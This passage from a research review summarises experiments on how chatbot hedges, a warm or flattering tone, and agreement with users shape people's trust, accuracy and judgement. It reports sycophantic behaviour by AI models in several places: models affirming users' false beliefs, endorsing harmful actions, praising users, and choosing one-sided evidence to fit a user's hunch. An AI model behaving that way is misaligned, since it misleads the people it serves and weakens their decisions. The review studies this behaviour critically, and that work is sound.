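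Readers also disagree about what a phrase means. Terranova and colleagues recruited ten native speakers of each of seven languages and kept the ratings of seven to ten per language. For each of 80 answers, these readers gave the lowest and highest chance of being right that the AI seemed to express. The average range was 22 to 29 percentage points wide, depending on the language. Some phrases, such as "I guess d" in English, split readers into groups that interpreted them differently. In Japanese, readers disagreed about an answer meaning "I can't assert it, but it may be a", apparently because some took the double hedge as near-zero confidence and others as moderate doubt.

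The averages also differed by language. Italian and Hindi speakers gave the weakest hedges higher values than speakers of the other languages did, while Japanese speakers gave the strongest assertions lower values. GPT-5 mini had written the phrases separately in each language, so some of the difference may come from the phrases rather than the readers. Either way, if a company offers its chatbot in several languages, an Italian user may read a hedge meant as a serious warning as only mild doubt.

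### Whether hedges improve decisions

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran one of the first large experiments on how people respond to a chatbot's hedges. They asked 404 people difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Some participants had no AI, while three other groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. One of these groups saw only unhedged answers. The other two sometimes saw hedges, which were first-person for one group ("I'm not sure, but…") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but…").

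First-person hedges made participants less confident in the system, less likely to agree with it, and more accurate in their own answers. In an exploratory analysis, the gain in accuracy was linked to less overreliance on wrong answers, though some overreliance remained. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. One possible reason is that readers can take "It's not clear" to mean that doctors disagree, which doesn't give them a reason to doubt this particular answer.

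The gain in accuracy is surprising because the researchers placed the hedges at random, on right and wrong answers alike. A hedge like that carries no information about which answers are wrong. But participants could open the sources linked in each answer, so a hedge may have helped by sending them to look. (Poelitz and colleagues describe this experiment as finding no gain in accuracy, which is a mistake.)

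Poelitz and colleagues tested what happens when hedges do fall on errors. In their puzzle, a person sees a target pattern and tells an AI which pieces to place, but can't see the AI's pieces or its board. The researchers showed 210 people in the UK recorded exchanges of this kind. After each of the AI's messages, participants said whether they would accept the placement, undo it, ask about it or give a clearer instruction. The AI had placed the right piece only 36% of the time. Each participant saw one version of the messages:

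| What participants saw | Accepted right placements | Accepted wrong placements |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Message plus an exact description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description plus hedges on wrong placements | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description plus hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| Original message plus a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

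With the original messages, people accepted right and wrong placements at the same rate. The AI often repeated their instruction, which gave them nothing to check. Having the AI describe the piece it had placed lowered acceptance of errors by 21 percentage points, although it sounded exactly as confident as before. Someone who asked for a pink spiral and reads that the AI placed a blue one can spot the error even if the AI expresses no doubt.

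In the third version, the researchers used the answer key to hedge about half of the wrong placements and none of the right ones. Acceptance of the hedged errors fell from 59% to 34%. Acceptance of right placements went from 79% to 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People told right placements from wrong ones about as well as those who could see the board. Well-placed hedges can therefore help a great deal, but a working chatbot has no answer key to guide where it puts them.

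The fourth version used a method that a real product could adopt. It hedged a message when the AI's separately stated confidence fell below a threshold, which the researchers set so that hedges would be about as frequent as errors. Of the 42 placements it flagged, 29 (69%) were wrong. This was only slightly better than flagging at random, since 64% of all placements were wrong.

These hedges made the AI sound just as unsure as the well-placed ones did, but they helped much less. When they were attached to errors, acceptance fell from 57% to 41%, which was not statistically significant. When they were attached to right placements, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%. The researchers report the second drop only descriptively because it rests on 13 placements. If the overall rates are taken at face value, the earlier accuracy formula for two-option decisions implies that these hedges would improve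 decisions overall only if the AI were right less than about 27% of the time.

### The errors that carry no hedge

Hedging some answers could also make errors in the others more convincing, because users may take the absence of a hedge as a guarantee. Poelitz and colleagues' data offer only weak support for this. When the hedges followed the AI's own uncertainty, acceptance of errors without a hedge rose from 56% to 62%, and people rated those placements about six points more likely to be right. The researchers don't report a significance test for the rise in acceptance.

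The version with well-placed hedges suggests the opposite. It also left about half of the errors unhedged, yet people accepted 37% of these, compared with 51% when they saw descriptions alone. Perhaps hedges that fit the descriptions made people read every message more carefully. But each version had different participants, who only said what they would do, so neither result settles whether a chatbot whose hedges miss most of its errors makes those errors more believable. Such a chatbot still leaves its users exposed to the errors it doesn't hedge.

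### Uncertainty by word, by step and for the whole answer

A hedge usually covers a whole sentence or answer, although one answer can mix solid facts with guesses. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tried showing doubt in finer detail. They gave 192 American graduates without medical jobs eight hard medical questions, along with GPT-4o-mini's answers, half of which were wrong. All participants could click links in the answers or search the web. One group saw no uncertainty information. The second saw a bar with a single score for the whole answer. The third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The fourth saw individual words shaded darker red the less certain the model had been of them.

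Shading uncertain words in red made people agree with the AI more often, 73.0% of the time compared with 67.4% in the group shown no uncertainty. Agreement rose by similar amounts for right and wrong answers. This may be because the shading shows the model's uncertainty about each word, which can be high for a choice between "painful" and "sore" but low for the wrong drug's name. An answer with only a few red patches may also look as though someone has checked the rest. Some participants found the shading useful for deciding what to check.

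The diagram of arguments didn't change agreement, but people checked the answers less often. They clicked a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% when the answer expressed no uncertainty, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They also felt less sure of their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer's reliability for themselves, so they needed outside sources less. People may also have checked less simply because the diagram looked thorough. Accuracy was 64.6% with the diagram and 65.7% when no uncertainty was expressed, so the reduced checking did no detectable harm, but the diagram brought no benefit either.

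None of the displays improved accuracy. Accuracy was lowest, at 61.7%, with the single score for the whole answer, though the differences were not significant. Poor uncertainty scores from GPT-4o-mini may explain this, since the researchers deliberately kept cases in which the model was confidently wrong. They also used a different graphic and a different method of estimating uncertainty for each level of detail, so the effects cannot be attributed to the level of detail alone.

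### What people do in real conversations

The hedges in Kim and colleagues' study may have prompted people to check, while the diagram in Villavicencio and colleagues' study had the opposite effect. Chat logs give limited evidence from outside experiments. Biswas and Lin used them to distinguish checking an answer ("Are you sure?") from challenging it with a correction. When an answer contained uncertain wording, the ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 4% higher. In conversations about technical problems, uncertain wording went with an 8% higher checking ratio but a 14% lower challenging ratio. Users with a technical problem may take a hedge as an invitation to work it out together with the chatbot.

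These differences are small. The topic, purpose and stage of a conversation predicted users' reactions better than the features of the answer did, but neither predicted them well. The logs also don't record any checking outside the chat, and they can't show whether a check led users to the correct answer.

Answers in the same logs also expressed confidence by appealing to outside authority, which the experiments on hedges leave out. About 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts, reports or some other authority, but only 1.3% included a web address. The program that detected these appeals often flagged answers that had none, and correcting for this lowers the 32% to about 21%. Even then, about sixteen answers appealed to an authority for every one that included a web address. If hedges help mainly by prompting people to check, they will help less when the answer doesn't show people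 where to check.

### Turning a probability into a phrase

To produce a calibrated hedge, a developer has to correct the model's internal estimate and then find words that convey it. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, built a system that does this after the model has written its answer. In the most successful version, the model answers the same question 20 times, and the system estimates confidence from how many of the answers share the most common meaning. It then adjusts this estimate, *p*, with a standard method called Platt scaling:

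**corrected confidence = σ(w · logit(p) + b)**

Here logit(*p*) is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and σ turns the result back into a probability. The developer finds *w* and *b* by fitting the formula to questions with known answers. With the invented values *w* = 0.5 and *b* = −0.25, an estimate of 99% becomes 89%, 90% becomes 70%, and 60% becomes 49%.

The system then searches a list of hedges that records how confident each one sounds and how much people's interpretations of it vary. It selects the five closest to the corrected confidence, and another language model draws on them to rewrite the answer. If the corrected confidence is 70%, "This is a viral infection" might become "This is probably viral".

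A system that gives a rewriting model a corrected confidence level and a list of phrases to express it reduced calibration error by up to 58% across three sets of questions and five models. It also reduced by up to 66% a second measure, which penalises an answer most when it is wrong and readers agree that it sounds sure. In one version, the second measure improved by only 10% on average on a set of exam questions, and the change varied so much between models that some may have got worse. The full system did better than telling a model to hedge. It also did better than giving the rewriting model the corrected confidence without the phrases, so the choice of words evidently matters.

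However, the readers in this test were three small language models. Yeh and colleagues compared the models' ratings with human ones, but didn't test whether people made better decisions with the rewritten answers. The list also gives each phrase a single range of meanings. The Italian and Japanese readers in Terranova and colleagues' study would probably need their own lists, and even then, two people could interpret the same "probably" as different odds.

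A deeper limit is that Platt scaling can't separate right answers from wrong ones if the original confidence estimates don't. It changes the numbers but keeps their order (or reverses it, if *w* is negative). Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and its internal confidence is unrelated to which answers are right. The best fit then has *w* near zero, so every answer gets a corrected confidence of about 70% and a similar "probably". The chatbot is then well calibrated, but its hedges don't help users tell which answers are more likely to be right.

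Poelitz and colleagues found a similar case. On the placements they showed to people, GPT-4.1's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.5, meaning it was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. When they filled the board with pieces resembling the right one, errors rose from 19% to 50%, but the models' uncertainty barely changed. The models often moved their confidence to one wrong piece instead of spreading it over the lookalikes. Vague instructions did make them less certain, so a chatbot might hedge properly when a user's question is unclear but still sound sure when it has mixed up two similar things.

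If a chatbot is almost always cautious, users may also learn to ignore its caution. The experiments here can't show whether they do. Kim and colleagues' participants took notice of random hedges, and Villavicencio and colleagues' study lasted about 24 minutes, too short for participants to learn how reliable the scores were. Poelitz and colleagues cite earlier work by Rechkemmer and Yin in which an AI's observed accuracy affected people's acceptance of its advice more than its stated confidence did. Someone who sees fifty answers marked "I'm not sure" turn out to be right would have good reason to stop reading those words, and would then miss the warning when an answer is wrong.

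## Warm and flattering tone

A warm chatbot might tell the person with the sore throat "That sounds miserable" and then give the same advice as a neutral one. The opening could make the person more willing to follow that advice. But training a model to write such openings may also change its advice, and it might become more likely to say that antibiotics are worth a try. Researchers can study the effect on users by showing people the same answer in two tones. They can study the effect on advice without human readers, by retraining a model to sound warm and counting its mistakes.

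### Retraining models to sound warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, retrained five models: Llama 8B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o. They took 1,617 conversations donated by ChatGPT users, with 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite every reply in a warmer style. According to the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), they asked GPT-4o for empathy, caring language, reassurance and validation of the user's feelings, but told it to keep every factual detail and add little length. They checked 50 of the rewritten replies against the originals, then trained each model on the warm versions.

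The researchers compared each warm model with its original on four sets of questions with checkable answers. The medical questions were exam questions reworded as if someone were asking about a relative. GPT-4o marked the answers, and the researchers checked a sample of its marks against marks given by people.

| Questions | Rise in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
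| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and other disinformation | 5.4 |
| General knowledge | 4.9 |

The original models were wrong on 4% to 35% of the questions, depending on the set. The average rise in the error rate was 7.4 percentage points in a statistical model that controlled for the task and the language model. The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average for any of the four sets and presumably describes the worst-affected models and conditions. In the press release, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote "up to 30% less accurate", which is even less precise.

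A summary of the paper on the Oxford Internet Institute's website (2026) gives an example of these errors. Most models respond that coughing does not prevent a heart attack, but a warm model might call it "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief". Someone with chest pain could take that as a reason to wait before calling an ambulance.

### Sad users and mistaken users

People often tell a chatbot how they feel while asking it a factual question. To imitate this, Ibrahim and colleagues added a sentence such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately" to the same questions. Without an added sentence, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the sentence expressed sadness and narrowed to 5.2 points when it expressed admiration for the model or deference to it. Anger and happiness made no significant difference.

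The researchers also added false beliefs to the questions, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." All the models made more errors when this was done, but the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. The warm models were also about 40% more likely to affirm a false belief. The two figures are consistent if the original models were wrong on roughly 27% of these questions. When the user expressed both a false belief and an emotion, the gap was 12.1 points.

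So the training had its largest effect on users who were upset and mistaken. The researchers suggest that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other, so a model that learns warmth from human text also learns to avoid contradiction. They also suggest that human raters have rewarded warmth over correctness in earlier training. The experiment doesn't test either explanation.

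A later study suggests that emotion can also affect answers in other ways. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) put 1,664 test questions into sad, angry, happy and desperate messages. The small models they tested became slightly less sycophantic, if anything, but accuracy on medical reasoning fell in five of the six versions. For Llama 8B without retraining, it fell from 43% to 29%, partly because the model sometimes gave referrals to crisis services instead of answering the medical question.

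### Whether warmth is the cause

Retraining can damage a model whatever style it teaches, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether warmth itself explained the rise in errors. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models' replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, but adjusting for length only reduced the rise in errors from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

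In the most informative check, the researchers created cold models by retraining Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above those of the original models to 13 points below, and were consistently lower than those of the warm models. If retraining on these conversations were enough to cause the warm models' errors, the cold models should have made them too.

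However, a cold rewrite is also a change of style, and a concise one may help a model to answer accurately. Shi and colleagues therefore added a control that the Oxford experiment lacked: they trained models on the original replies, with no rewriting at all. They used 15,870 conversations from the same public source and three models of about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Averaged over the three models, accuracy changed as follows:

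| Test | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −7.0 points | −5.7 points |
| General knowledge | −7.0 points | −6.7 points |
| Medical knowledge | −5.0 points | −5.3 points |

Training on warm replies hurt models' performance about as much as training on unaltered ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause is a mismatch between the training material and the tests. Models trained on long, rambling conversations get worse at short factual questions.

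This is a serious objection, but it doesn't fully explain the Oxford results, because the cold models were trained on the same conversations and mostly kept their accuracy. Model size may explain some of the disagreement. Shi and colleagues used only small models and about ten times as many conversations, and in the Oxford experiment only the smallest model's score fell on the standard test of broad knowledge. Training the larger Oxford models on the unaltered replies would show how much of their decline came from warmth. Until someone does that, the 7.4 points are best read as the effect of one retraining method, with warmth probably an important part of it.

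All five models in the Oxford experiment date from 2024, and developers now use more elaborate post-training than a single round of training on rewritten replies. The experiment therefore can't show whether the leading models of late 2026 would lose accuracy in the same way. It is more relevant to small companies that build companion or counselling apps by retraining an existing model, since many of them use similar methods.

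### Asking for warmth in a prompt

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested putting their warmth instructions in the system prompts of three models instead of retraining them. Accuracy again tended to fall, but less than after retraining and not on every task. The largest drops, 14 points for Qwen 32B and 12 for Llama 70B, came when users stated false beliefs.

Shi and colleagues found that the same kind of friendly prompt could raise or lower a model's test scores. It lowered GPT-4o mini's score on general knowledge from 73% to 62%, but a prompt that asked for warmth only when the user's message was emotional avoided nearly all the loss. It raised Llama 8B's score in mathematics from 39% to 65%, perhaps because a detailed prompt made the model work through its reasoning. However, it halved the same model's score in medical reasoning. A deployer therefore can't infer from one model or task how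 a friendly prompt will affect another.

### The same answer in a warmer voice

Even if a warm chatbot is just as accurate as a neutral one, its tone may change what people do with its answers. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions along with a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. For one group, the chatbot had rewritten its neutral answers to include emotional words, emojis, the opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly closing line. Participants could ask the chatbot more questions or look elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

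A warm tone roughly doubled the odds that someone would agree with a wrong answer. It also seemed to raise agreement with right answers by nearly as much, though that effect narrowly missed statistical significance. It had no detectable effect on whether people checked the answers or on how many questions they got right. Whether people checked depended mostly on the person: 82 people visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none.

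Warmth may have raised both *r* and *w*, the rates in the earlier formula at which people accept right and wrong advice. If a chatbot is right half the time, as this one was, equal increases in the two rates cancel out. If it is right 90% of the time, they would improve accuracy on average, because most of the extra acceptance would be of right answers. But the formula assumes two options, and these questions had four. Someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could easily choose another wrong one, so the extra agreement with wrong answers reduced accuracy less than it would have in a yes-or-no decision.

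The result on wrong answers is tentative because it was one of many effects the researchers tested, and across all answers, warmth had no significant effect on agreement. The two chatbots also differed less than their labels suggest, with participants rating the neutral one 4.8 out of 7 for warmth and the warm one 5.7.

### Compliments and changing positions

Compliments such as "Amazing question!" convey warmth, but praise can also make people suspicious. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, tested how praise combines with agreement. They had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with one of four chatbots, all based on GPT-4o and given the same background information. Each chatbot began with a balanced overview and asked for the person's opinion. Two then took the person's side, and the other two kept giving arguments for and against. In each pair, one chatbot paid compliments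 ("That's an excellent point!") and the other stayed neutral and professional.

Afterwards, participants rated how authentic the chatbot seemed, for example whether its messages had felt insincere. The average scores, out of 7, were:

| Tone | Took the user's side | Kept giving both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

When the chatbot shifted its position to agree with participants, compliments made the shift look insincere, and one participant compared the chatbot to a "yes man". In a neutral tone, the same shift seemed more authentic than a balanced position did. A participant who had talked with the neutral, agreeing chatbot thought it agreed because "I was making good points", although the researchers had instructed it to agree with whatever he said.

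People who found a chatbot more authentic also trusted it more. The researchers conclude that tone and agreement affect trust partly by changing how authentic the chatbot seems, but participants rated both in the same questionnaire, so trust may equally have influenced how authentic they found it. Compliments also made the chatbot feel more like a social presence, which was associated with higher trust, and agreement made people less irritated and less inclined to look for flaws. Flattery can therefore raise trust through some of these reactions and lower it through others.

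In the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026), Sun says that neutral wording makes this form of influence "much harder to detect". That is plausible, but the experiment measured how sincere the chatbots seemed, not whether people could spot the influence. The interaction between tone and agreement was also small, explaining about 2% of the variation in authenticity scores. Participants barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the complimentary chatbots 4.97 for qualities such as friendliness and praise and the neutral ones 4.81. Stronger flattery might have had a larger effect.

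The conversations lasted about six minutes and did not significantly change people's attitudes to self-driving cars overall. Among people who started with a clear opinion, 73% kept or strengthened it after talking with the neutral-toned chatbot that agreed with them, compared with 57% after talking with the neutral-toned chatbot that gave both sides. Sun and Wang don't report whether that difference is significant. If it is real, removing the compliments from a sycophantic chatbot could make it more persuasive. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a warmer style did not change how much the chatbot's endorsement affected people.

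### What warmth might be good for

Doctors have reasons other than flattery to be warm. Patients who feel at ease may mention an embarrassing symptom or ask the question that worries them, and the doctor can then give better advice. If a chatbot's warmth has the same effect, that benefit might justify a small loss of accuracy.

*Health Inquiry with AI* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in conversations between 48 people in mainland China and a health chatbot. The participants played characters with a general, sensitive or mental health problem. The chatbot expressed empathy in words, through visual cues, in both ways or not at all, and each participant used all four versions. The researchers counted how often people asked questions, expressed concerns, stated their own beliefs or wishes, or volunteered information.

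Empathetic words made people's messages five or six Chinese characters longer on average, but had no significant effect on any of the four behaviours. The extra text may have been mostly politeness. The topic had a much larger effect. People asked more questions about the sensitive problem, and expressed more concerns and volunteered more information about the mental health problem.

This is weak evidence against the idea that warmth encourages disclosure. The participants were playing characters, so they had no embarrassing secrets of their own to hold back, and with only 48 of them the study could have missed a modest effect. But the study does suggest that longer messages are a poor sign that users have told a chatbot anything useful about their health.

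The evidence on comfort is also thin. *The Effect of Empathic Expression Levels in Virtual Human Interaction* (2025) compared three versions of an on-screen character. People felt clearly more emotional empathy from the version that expressed empathy on video than from the neutral version. When the character expressed empathy only in its dialogue, the difference from the neutral version was marginal. Most chatbots have only words, and people who feel that a character is empathetic don't necessarily feel better afterwards.

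Warmth might also keep people using a service long enough to benefit from it. None of these experiments followed people over time, so the closest evidence is that Sun and Wang's participants were more willing to keep using a chatbot if it felt like a social presence, as the complimentary ones did. Continued use is good for people only if the service helps them, and an engaging voice could also encourage emotional dependence.

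### Training for warmth and accuracy together

A chatbot can comfort someone without agreeing with them. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding both warmth and accuracy in training, or using examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies. They didn't test either method.

Shi and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 4,803 training examples that resembled their test questions. In one version, every reply was warm. In the other, the tone matched the task: direct for mathematics, firm when a user pushed a view, professional for medicine, and warm for emotional support. Even the model trained on uniformly warm replies lost no more than 3 points on tests of general knowledge, common misconceptions or medical knowledge. So training a model to be warm doesn't have to damage its knowledge, at least when the training examples resemble the test.

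The results were different on a test of honesty, which checked whether models contradicted their own beliefs under pressure. Uniform warmth lowered the three models' scores by 23, 9 and 13 points. With tone matched to the task, two models lost 8 and 6 points and the third gained 20. These results fit the Oxford finding better than the study's title suggests, because the warm models could still give the correct answers but were less likely to stick to them. Matching tone to the task sacrificed some warmth, and all the models still sided with the user more than 90% of the time on a separate test of sycophancy. In a preliminary experiment with one small model, rewarding empathy directly made it more empathetic but weakened its factual recall and honesty.

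The evidence from newer models is more encouraging. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer models in conversations where an AI played a user who kept pushing for a preferred answer. In an example used to explain the scoring rules, a team leader is frustrated that a colleague missed a deadline and suspects it was deliberate. A good reply would acknowledge the frustration and say that a missed deadline doesn't prove intent. An AI judge scored sycophancy separately from coldness, defined as ignoring or distorting what users had shared or overriding their choices.

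With an ordinary prompt, Grok 4.6 was sycophantic in 26% of the relevant conversations and cold in 26%. GPT-6 Astra was about as sycophantic, at 27%, but cold in only 1%. A model therefore doesn't have to be cold to resist pressure as well as Grok did. The researchers then tried a prompt that asked for accuracy, and another that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth:

| Model and failure | Ordinary prompt | Accuracy prompt | Prompt for both |
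|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophantic | 64.4% | 7.4% | 24.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash: cold | 5.5% | 41.8% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra: sycophantic | 27.4% | 3.1% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra: cold | 0.9% | 15.5% | 0.9% or less |

The accuracy prompt greatly reduced sycophancy in all eight models but made every one of them colder. The prompt asking for both accuracy and warmth removed much of the sycophancy in the four models the researchers tried it on, without making any of them colder. They had to ask for warmth explicitly, because a shorter accuracy prompt that only allowed it still made two of four models colder.

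The accuracy prompt was always better at preventing sycophancy, so some trade-off remains. Pulipaka and colleagues adjusted the combined prompt by hand until it scored well under their own scoring rules, so it may do less well elsewhere. Because an AI played the users, the test can't show whether real people who received both sympathy and a correction would change their minds.

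## Agreement with the user and its effect on judgement and choice

In Pulipaka and colleagues' test, an AI played the users. Four other research programmes have measured how agreement affects real people, and their results seem to conflict. In the experiments of Cheng and colleagues, Rathje and colleagues, and Batista and Griffiths, chatbots that agreed with people made them surer of their own views. But Conlon and Schwardmann found that talking to an ordinary, somewhat sycophantic chatbot moved people's choices away from their initial inclinations.

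### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues began by comparing 11 models with people. They used 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about possibly harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. They picked only forum posts whose readers had blamed the person asking. For the advice and the harmful statements, another language model judged whether each reply endorsed what the user had done or planned, and the researchers calculated:

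**endorsement rate = explicit endorsements / (explicit endorsements + explicit non-endorsements)**

The models sided with the user on 51% of the forum posts and endorsed 47% of the harmful actions. On the requests for advice, the models endorsed the user about 87% of the time on average, compared with 39% for humans.

Cheng and colleagues sum this up by writing that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans", but the figure is a difference in percentage points. The paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate of 39%, and The Decoder gives the range as 38 to 55 percentage points. On requests for advice, then, the models endorsed users more than twice as often as people did. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* repeats the figure as "49 percent more likely", which would wrongly put the models at about 58%.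 The 49 is probably the average of the 48, 51 and 47 from the three collections. If so, it isn't purely a comparison with people, because the paper gives no human rate for the harmful statements.

The endorsement rate also leaves out replies that took no explicit stand, which were the majority. For the typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 replies to requests for advice counted. In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues also calculated endorsements as a share of all replies. By that measure, nine of the eleven models still endorsed users more often than people did, while two endorsed them less often.

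The 51% figure for forum posts shows that models often excused behaviour that readers condemned, but it does not by itself show that they lean towards the user. The models had to choose between two verdicts, so random answers would have sided with the user half the time. Testing for a lean would also require the models' verdicts on posts where readers had cleared the person asking.

### Quarrels with other people

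In two vignette experiments, with 804 and 801 participants, people imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the forum. They then read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the forum's readers that they were in the wrong. In a third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o over eight turns. All of them then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. On seven-point scales, endorsement made this much difference:

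| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Vignettes with warm or neutral wording | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Vignettes with a human or AI label | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chats | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Willingness to repair fell by 28%, 21% and 10%. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the quarrel, though they did not send them. Among those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. Writing an unsent apology is still closer to apologising than choosing a number on a scale is.

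In the experiment on labels, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, though AI had written all of them. People trusted the supposed human more and rated the reply more highly. But like warm wording, the label had no significant effect on either judgement rating, and endorsement shifted people's judgement about as much under both labels. Telling users that an answer comes from an AI is therefore unlikely to protect them from the effect of its agreement.

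Endorsement had a larger effect on people who saw the adviser as objective. Participants did not seem to find a chatbot less objective when it took the user's side. When they described the chatbot in their own words, 7% of those who had talked with the endorsing version called it objective or unbiased, as did 8% of those who had talked with the critical one.

These experiments compare supportive replies with critical ones. In the live chats, the researchers told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". They did not include a neutral chatbot, because they found that people often read neutral replies as approval. They also had no group that decided without a chatbot. Much of the one-point gap could therefore come from critical replies making people doubt themselves.

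Cheng and colleagues show that the supporter was realistic. When they gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the earlier turns of the same conversations, these models endorsed users at rates close to the supporter's. However, those turns included the experimental chatbots' own replies, which may have influenced the models' answers.

The live chats show that a chatbot's stance can shift judgement about real conflicts, but not which group's judgement was more accurate. The researchers asked for conflicts in which reasonable people could take either side. For example, someone who left a hostile friend out of a party may be right not to apologise. In the vignettes, by contrast, the forum's verdict gives some reason to think that endorsement made people's judgement worse.

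### Political opinions and self-regard

*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes experiments by Rathje and colleagues. In the first, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and their certainty about it, talked with GPT-4o, and rated both again. One version of the chatbot had instructions to validate their views, another had instructions to question them, and a third had no instructions. A control group talked with the chatbot about owning cats and dogs instead. The second experiment repeated this with GPT-5 and three more topics (abortion, immigration and universal healthcare).

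Validating and questioning chatbots had small effects on users' attitudes. According to Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, a validating chatbot raised the extremity of attitudes by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04, while a questioning one lowered extremity by 2.28. A chatbot given no instructions did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had expected it to.

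A third experiment, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, tested the effects of facts and validation separately. The chatbots agreed or disagreed with the user, either with supporting facts or without any. When the chatbots gave facts, people who talked with an agreeing one ended up with more extreme attitudes than those who talked with a disagreeing one. Without facts, there was no such difference. Part of the difference presumably arose because opposing facts moderated people's views, so supporting facts had a smaller effect than the full difference. The results still suggest that validation alone has little effect on political attitudes in a short conversation. A chatbot that never compliments users could still make their views more extreme by mentioning only the facts that support those views.

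Agreeable chatbots also made people more likely to rate themselves above average on qualities such as intelligence and empathy. People are unlikely to learn much about their own empathy from facts about gun control, so validation seems the likelier cause. Inflated self-regard could affect later decisions, for instance by making someone less inclined to seek a second opinion, but the experiments didn't track those decisions.

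### Evidence chosen to fit a hunch

A one-sided set of facts can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose that 80% of the reviews of good restaurants are positive, compared with 20% of the reviews of bad ones. A user thinks a certain restaurant is equally likely to be good or bad. Bayes' rule gives the right way to revise the odds after each review:

**new odds of good = old odds × (chance of this review if good / chance of this review if bad)**

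A positive review multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a negative one divides them by 4.

The restaurant is in fact bad. A chatbot that picks five reviews at random would typically show four negative ones and one positive one. The odds that the restaurant is good then fall from 1:1 to 1:64, and the user is rightly 98.5% sure that it is bad.

A sycophantic chatbot asks the user to guess whether a restaurant is good or bad, then picks genuine reviews in the proportions that would hold if the guess were right. A user who guesses "good" sees four positive reviews and one negative one, and becomes 98.5% sure that the restaurant is good. One who guesses "bad" sees the reverse and becomes equally sure that it's bad. Both users do the arithmetic correctly, but they are no more likely to be right than when they guessed.

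Batista and Griffiths prove in general that when a chatbot fits its evidence to users' hunches, each user grows more certain with every further example, but users as a group get no closer to the truth. They assume that how often people guess an answer matches how likely they think it is, so someone who thinks a restaurant has a 70% chance of being good guesses "good" 70% of the time. Each kind of evidence then turns up exactly as often as the user expected before asking, which leaves beliefs unchanged on average.

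The users' only mistake is to assume that the chatbot picked its examples fairly. If they knew how it chose the reviews, they would stay at 50%, because they would have seen the same ones whether the restaurant was good or bad. The United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a similar model, in which a perfectly rational user grows more confident each time a chatbot validates an idea.

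Batista and Griffiths tested the argument with GPT-5.1 in their number game, whose hidden rule was that all three numbers are even. Players saw 2-4-6 and then two more sequences from the chatbot. After each sequence, they guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
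| To contradict the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

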